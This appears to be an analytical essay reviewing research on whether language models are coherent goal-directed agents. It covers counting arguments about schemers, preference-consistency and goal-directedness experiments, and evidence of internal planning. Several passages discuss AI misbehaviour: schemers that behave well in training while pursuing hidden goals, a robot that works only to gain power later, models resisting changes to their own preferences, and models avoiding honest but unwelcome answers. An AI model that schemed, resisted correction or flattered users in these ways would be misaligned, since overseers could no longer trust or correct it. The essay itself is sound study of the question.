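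Counting parameter settings might still favour schemers. Suppose it takes g bits to specify the goal that engineers want, while a schemer can have any goal but needs c extra bits for its strategic reasoning. Schemers then correspond to 2^(g − c) times as many settings as non-schemers. If g is 12 and c is 8, there are 16 times as many settings for schemers. If g is 8 and c is 12, there are 16 times as many for non-schemers. Belrose and Pope expect the reasoning to require many extra bits, because long chains of if-then steps are hard for networks to learn. One commenter replied that a very capable system would already be able to plan and deceive, so scheming might need little extra.

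Another commenter used CoinRun to defend Belrose and Pope. Astronomically many strange rules would have fit the training levels, a few of which had randomly placed coins, but the agents learned to go for the coin. This is good evidence against expecting an arbitrary goal whenever many goals fit the data. It is weaker evidence about schemers, because a capable schemer would also go for the coin in training, wherever the researchers put it, and the CoinRun agents were far too simple to scheme.

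*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the dispute to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. It has no answer until we specify how to choose the line. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random.

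A commenter objected that training, unlike the puzzle, does use a particular procedure, and that almost any plausible distribution would make friendly goals rare. The post's author replied that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, but evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs. The commenter is right that training has a definite distribution of results, even though we don't know it. But that distribution depends on the training data, the initial weights and how training changes them, so we can learn more about it by studying training than by counting goals. Counting can be a reasonable starting point when we know nothing else.

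### What behaviour in one setting rules out in another

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how far we can predict a finished system's behaviour in a new setting from what it has done so far. They assume that the agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever it expects to work best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the original setting. They also assume that we know what the agent is trying to achieve and have plenty of data about the results of each decision.

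The main example is a medical AI system that chooses between two drugs, A and B. In a simplified version, 40% of patients have normal blood pressure. Drug B works for all of these patients, and drug A works for half of them. Doctors now want to use the system for people who also take a pill that gives everyone normal blood pressure.

We can't tell which drug the system will choose, because the data don't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were normal. If the system believes only B would help them, it will expect B to work for 100% of patients and A for 20%. If it believes only A would help them, it will expect B to work for 40% and A for 80%. Both beliefs fit the data, so the advantage it expects from B could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points.

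Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when we can rule out a decision. In this example, we can rule out A if and only if

P(normal pressure and success with B) + P(normal pressure and failure with A) > 1.

Here the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If a proportion p of patients had normal blood pressure and the drugs worked equally well within that group, the sum would be p + p/2, so we could rule out A once p was above two thirds. The more common the new conditions were in the original setting, the more we can predict. Data from several settings can also help. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, not how, we can't use its past behaviour to rule anything out.

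We can predict even less if we aren't sure what the system is trying to achieve. Suppose it pursues a proxy for health, and we know only that the proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers. Measured by the proxy, the expected advantage of B could then be anywhere from −64 to +82 points. Even if the proxy were satisfied every time a patient recovered, the lower limit would be −60 instead of −40, because the proxy might also be satisfied when a patient hadn't recovered. If we know nothing about how the proxy relates to health, the limits are −100 and +100, and we can't rule out either drug.

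These limits apply to an observer who has only behavioural data. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing part of the causal structure can narrow the range, and a training record can also help. If half the machines in a robot's training had faulty lights and the robot still mended nearly all of them, it can't have been relying on the lights alone. But the record wouldn't rule out the possibility that the robot mended machines only to gain power later.

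## Do today's language models have the properties the theory predicts?

The theorems about agents apply to any system that meets their conditions, but only experiments can show whether a real system does. Large language models are the obvious systems to test, since people already use them as agents and nobody designed them to have a utility function or a model of the world. If capable agents tend to have consistent preferences, use their abilities to pursue their goals, and plan ahead, the most capable models should show at least some signs of these properties.

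### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples.

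They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, giving every outcome an average utility and a variance. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak has 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot with probability

Φ((1 − 0)/√(0.5 + 0.5)) = 0.84,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Such functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

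Some of the results bear on instrumental convergence. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, as the thesis suggests. But they were more opposed to gaining power by force, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power didn't change with model size. We might expect this of agents with scruples like Thorstad's, although a model's stated preferences are weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to gain power.

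The models had to answer A or B. Thornley's agent, which has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, would also pick one if it had to, so a forced choice can't reveal the gaps in preferences that the completeness axiom rules out. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* didn't replicate when a model could also say it was indifferent. They also put survey questions to five models and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the possible answers. This often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the same survey.

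Combining the answers from both orders can hide such effects. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They used seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders. Each combination of severity and order gave one set of choices, for 12 sets per model and 60 in total. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking. Random choices would do so about once in 416 attempts, because seven violations make 21 pairs, and only 7! = 5,040 of the 2²¹ possible sets of answers are rankings.

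But the rankings were unstable. Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or changed how the set failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In just 8 of the 60 sets, the model favoured the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, forming a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and it was nearly the same one. These average rankings didn't match the ranking in any individual set. The following made-up probabilities show how this can happen:

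| Choice | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Each set contains a cycle, but the average ranks A above B and B above C. Averaging over the two orders of the same question is easier to defend than averaging over different questions, because it can cancel out a tendency to choose whichever option comes first. We still can't infer from that average what a model will do for a user who asks once. The models in this experiment also had to answer without reasoning first, which might have made them less consistent.

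Some of the inconsistency has a pattern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four kinds of comparison. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that a single ranking with the same random noise on every item couldn't explain the models' choices, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

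One proposal is that a model has several rankings and picks one at random for each answer. A model that used the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often would choose A over B two times out of three, and would choose B over C and C over A just as often. Several rankings often predicted models' choices better than one did. However, this was also true for some models when they compared the populations of American cities, where only one ranking is correct, so having several rankings needn't mean having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings for the cities, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one for everything except jokes.

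### Do these preferences affect what a model does?

A model that chooses between imaginary outcomes doesn't have to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to choose a task and then do it. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, which supports the trend in *Utility Engineering*. Most models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. All 20 avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't welcome. Several models also strongly favoured options in one position on the page, and the researchers removed this bias from the scores.

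Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low in the model's preferences. Judges who couldn't see which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

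Judges preferred the version written after a direct appeal for effort 77% of the time, so the models could have done better work. The models also responded to the sponsor, doing worse work when it was going to fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor. So these models had a consistent ranking of outcomes but didn't adjust their effort to match it. A utility function that summarises a model's answers to one kind of question may therefore be of little use for predicting what the model does elsewhere.

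Beliefs have done better in such tests. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone who assigns the disease a probability z should order the test if 2z > 1 − z, or z > 1/3. They should make the same decision if told to test whenever the probability exceeds one third.

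Smolin and Wilder inferred one number per case from a model's decisions and used it to predict the model's stated probabilities, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Less capable models did much worse. Adding a second number per case did not detectably improve the predictions. This is good evidence that a capable model's decisions and stated probabilities reflect the same consistent estimate of the facts, which is one of the two things Savage's theorem derives from an agent's preferences. But a simple medical risk calculator would also pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that a model is pursuing a goal.

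### Do models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested language models with their method for separating goal-directedness from ability. They measured each model's abilities on small tasks and used the results to predict how well it would do on a larger one. Its score is

(actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result).

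In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm. Averaging 16 readings would reduce this error to 0.2 cm. With five blocks to choose from, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough on its own to reach 17 cm but builds towers that average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice when it could have gained 2 cm, so its score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. If it reached 17 cm it would score 1, although a better measurer could build a taller tower.

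Most models scored below 1, even though no task had more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, which suggests that the score measures a general property of a model. Urging a model to try harder helped, but not enough to close the gap.

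Everitt and colleagues tested models that were available in early 2025. They left out models trained to reason at length, because those models often invented the results of their own actions. The scores may therefore not apply to later models. A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish quickly, in which case it could be accepting a shorter tower in order to pursue something else.

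*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a similar approach and adds distractions. It finds that a language model agent copes well with changes that don't make its task harder. However, irrelevant objects that look like goals can affect its behaviour, which is another form of the problem of the robot and the green light.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

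An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal would make the same kind of mistake each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) test whether models fail in this way by giving a model the same question at least 30 times and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always picks the same wrong answer and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

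One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. This was partly because those questions were harder, but when models attempted the same question several times, the attempts with more reasoning than usual also had more incoherent errors, despite being about as accurate as the others. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

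Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than through consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. But they measure incoherence as the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If a small model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, and a large one has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.1, incoherence rises from 20% to 91% while total error falls from 5 to 0.11. The large model is much closer to optimal, and so closer to meeting the conditions of theorems about low regret.

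This pattern appeared in small networks trained to imitate an optimiser. Larger networks had lower errors overall, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The networks seem to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun are an example of bias, because they kept making the same mistake. Inconsistency can also be easy to reduce, since averaging 16 answers to a question cuts the variance to a sixteenth, but a system that acts in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

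### Plans inside the network

Since these tests measure only behaviour, a lookup table could pass them. Other researchers have looked for plans inside trained networks, and some of the clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban from rewards, without a built-in model of the game or a built-in planner. They trained simple probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether the agent would step onto each square or push a box from it, and in which direction. The probes recovered the agent's route before it moved, and the route improved when the agent had extra time to compute first. When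 the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different route, the agent usually followed it.

The experiment by Richens and colleagues recovered models from agents that already had explicit ones. This agent developed its own, as their theorem leads us to expect of an agent that can handle many long tasks. The alterations also help to answer their worry that the knowledge might be in the probe rather than the network. If it had been only in the probe, using the probe to alter the network's activity shouldn't have changed the agent's route.

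Language models plan ahead in at least some cases. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit", the word it went on to end the line with. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

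So the model chose a rhyme and then found words that would lead to it, even though its training in predicting text had scored only one word at a time. This falls well short of the general-purpose search that Wentworth hopes to prove agents must have, because the model planned only a few words ahead and the experiment doesn't show whether the same mechanism plans anything else.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for values in the same way. They found that a simple probe could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as the model processed a description of it, and that in larger models the probe did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. But they don't describe testing whether changing this activity would change the choices, so this is weaker evidence than the results on planning.

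### Why the concept may fit badly

According to *Position*, the lack of one persisting agent is a problem under any definition of agency, because every definition requires us to be able to identify the agent and recognise it again later. A model's only continuity between exchanges comes from text that someone gives back to it. A user who shortens that text can erase a promise the model made, whereas a person may forget a promise but can't have it erased from memory by someone else editing a file.

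A language model multiplies large arrays of numbers. Gardner and Baulin (2025) argue in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* that calling some of those numbers beliefs or plans adds nothing to the mathematics and may hide what the system is doing. But on Dennett's view such words are justified if they help us predict behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that "belief" helps us do so.

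A more specific alternative is that a language model is something like a giant lookup table of shallow circuits. The model chooses each word by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, around a hundred in a large model, which limits how many steps of computation it can do in a row. On this view, training fills the network with a huge number of short procedures that can work on each other's output, and the model uses whichever ones fit the current text. It would then be capable without containing a general planner. This would explain why models in early 2026 often seemed to try one approach after another without learning much from the failures, and why their misbehaviour looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

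A set of short procedures that can be combined isn't a lookup table in Block's sense, because it can handle inputs that nobody listed. The limit on steps also matters less when a model writes out its reasoning, since each new word brings another pass through all the layers. Later passes can read much of the internal activity behind earlier words as well as the words themselves, so they receive far more than the roughly ten bits per word that supporters of the view cite as a limit. If short procedures can be combined into a search, a system made of them could still plan, just as a brain can plan although no single neuron does.

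*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) accepts that machines could be agents but denies that most current ones are. It calls a system "agentic" if its competence comes from a workflow engineers built around it, and "agentive" if its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning are internal to the system. For example, a model that follows a programmer's checklist would be agentic, while one that sets and revises its own subgoals would be agentive.

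The distinction helps predict what happens when the checklist runs out. But what counts as internal depends on where we draw the system's boundary, as Abel and colleagues argue about agents in general. If we count the checklist as part of the system, then the system's plan is internal. The paper's proposed general agent has a separately trained world model, so "internal" can't mean that everything is in one network.

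### A limit that models approach

Those who expect the theory to apply can reply that it describes a limit, as the ideal gas law does. No real gas is ideal, but the law is still informative because real gases follow it more closely as their pressure falls. Some of the evidence fits this view. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences in both *Utility Engineering* and *AI Revealed Preferences*, and their answers fitted a single belief more closely.

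The utility theorems don't apply to a model that violates their axioms, so a failed test wouldn't refute them. Experiments can refute the further claim that systems come closer to meeting the axioms as they become more capable. To be testable, that claim has to specify which preferences should become consistent, since a system could become very consistent about finishing its tasks while remaining inconsistent about everything else.

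This is roughly what we should expect if consistency comes from selection. Training on programming tasks penalises a model for undoing its own work, but barely penalises it for changing its mind about whether disloyalty is worse than disrespect. The instability that Wasson and colleagues found is therefore compatible with models being strongly consistent in the tasks they train on. But this instability counts against the broader prediction that a capable model will have one utility function over states of the world.

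A better test of the broader prediction would fit a ranking to a model's choices in one format, then use it to predict single answers in another format, without averaging. It would also repeat Zhou and Ackerman's experiment with models of increasing ability. If the predictions improved steadily with ability and models began to work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly, that would support the idea of a limit. If models that could complete increasingly long projects still reversed their rankings whenever two options swapped places, that would be strong evidence that such projects don't require preferences of this kind.

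Researchers would also have to separate the effects of capability from those of training, because newer models are more capable but developers have also trained them differently. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggest that this is because their training text largely overlaps. If so, part of the trend might come from the shared text rather than from any general pressure on capable agents. Comparing equally capable models with different training would help to distinguish these explanations.

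### Weights, character or system

All these tests require us to know what counts as the agent. Suppose a company uses a language model to sell a used car and the buyer uses the same model to negotiate, so that one copy tries to raise the price and the other tries to lower it. The model has no consistent preference about the price if the agent is the set of weights, but if each conversation contains its own agent, both agents may be perfectly consistent.

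Smolin and Wilder offer a way to compare such candidates. They let a model reason about a case, then made several copies of the conversation and questioned each one separately. If these copies agree with each other more than with fresh copies of the model, it makes sense to attribute the belief to the conversation. They found that models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so it is sometimes useful to distinguish what the copy in one conversation believes from what the underlying model believes.

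A third candidate for the agent is the character the model plays, such as the helpful assistant most users meet. This would explain how the same weights can produce a villain in one story and a doctor in another, each with its own preferences. But under these theories, a character can be an agent only if its behaviour is stable enough to predict. When Khan and colleagues prompted models to answer as people from particular cultures, the answers were erratic and unlike those of real people, even with carefully optimised prompts. The default assistant may be more stable because developers train it directly, but Wasson and colleagues' results show that models' default behaviour can still vary considerably.

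The last candidate for the agent is the whole system, including the model's tools and stored notes. This view is most plausible when a task lasts for days, because the plan may exist only in the notes. Suppose the maintenance robot runs on a language model, and its owners replace the model overnight with a newer one. In the morning the robot reads its notes and continues a half-finished repair. The agent still has yesterday's goal if it is the whole system, but if it is the set of weights, a new agent has taken over the repair. In that case, tests of the old model's preferences are little help in predicting what the new one will do in situations the notes don't cover.
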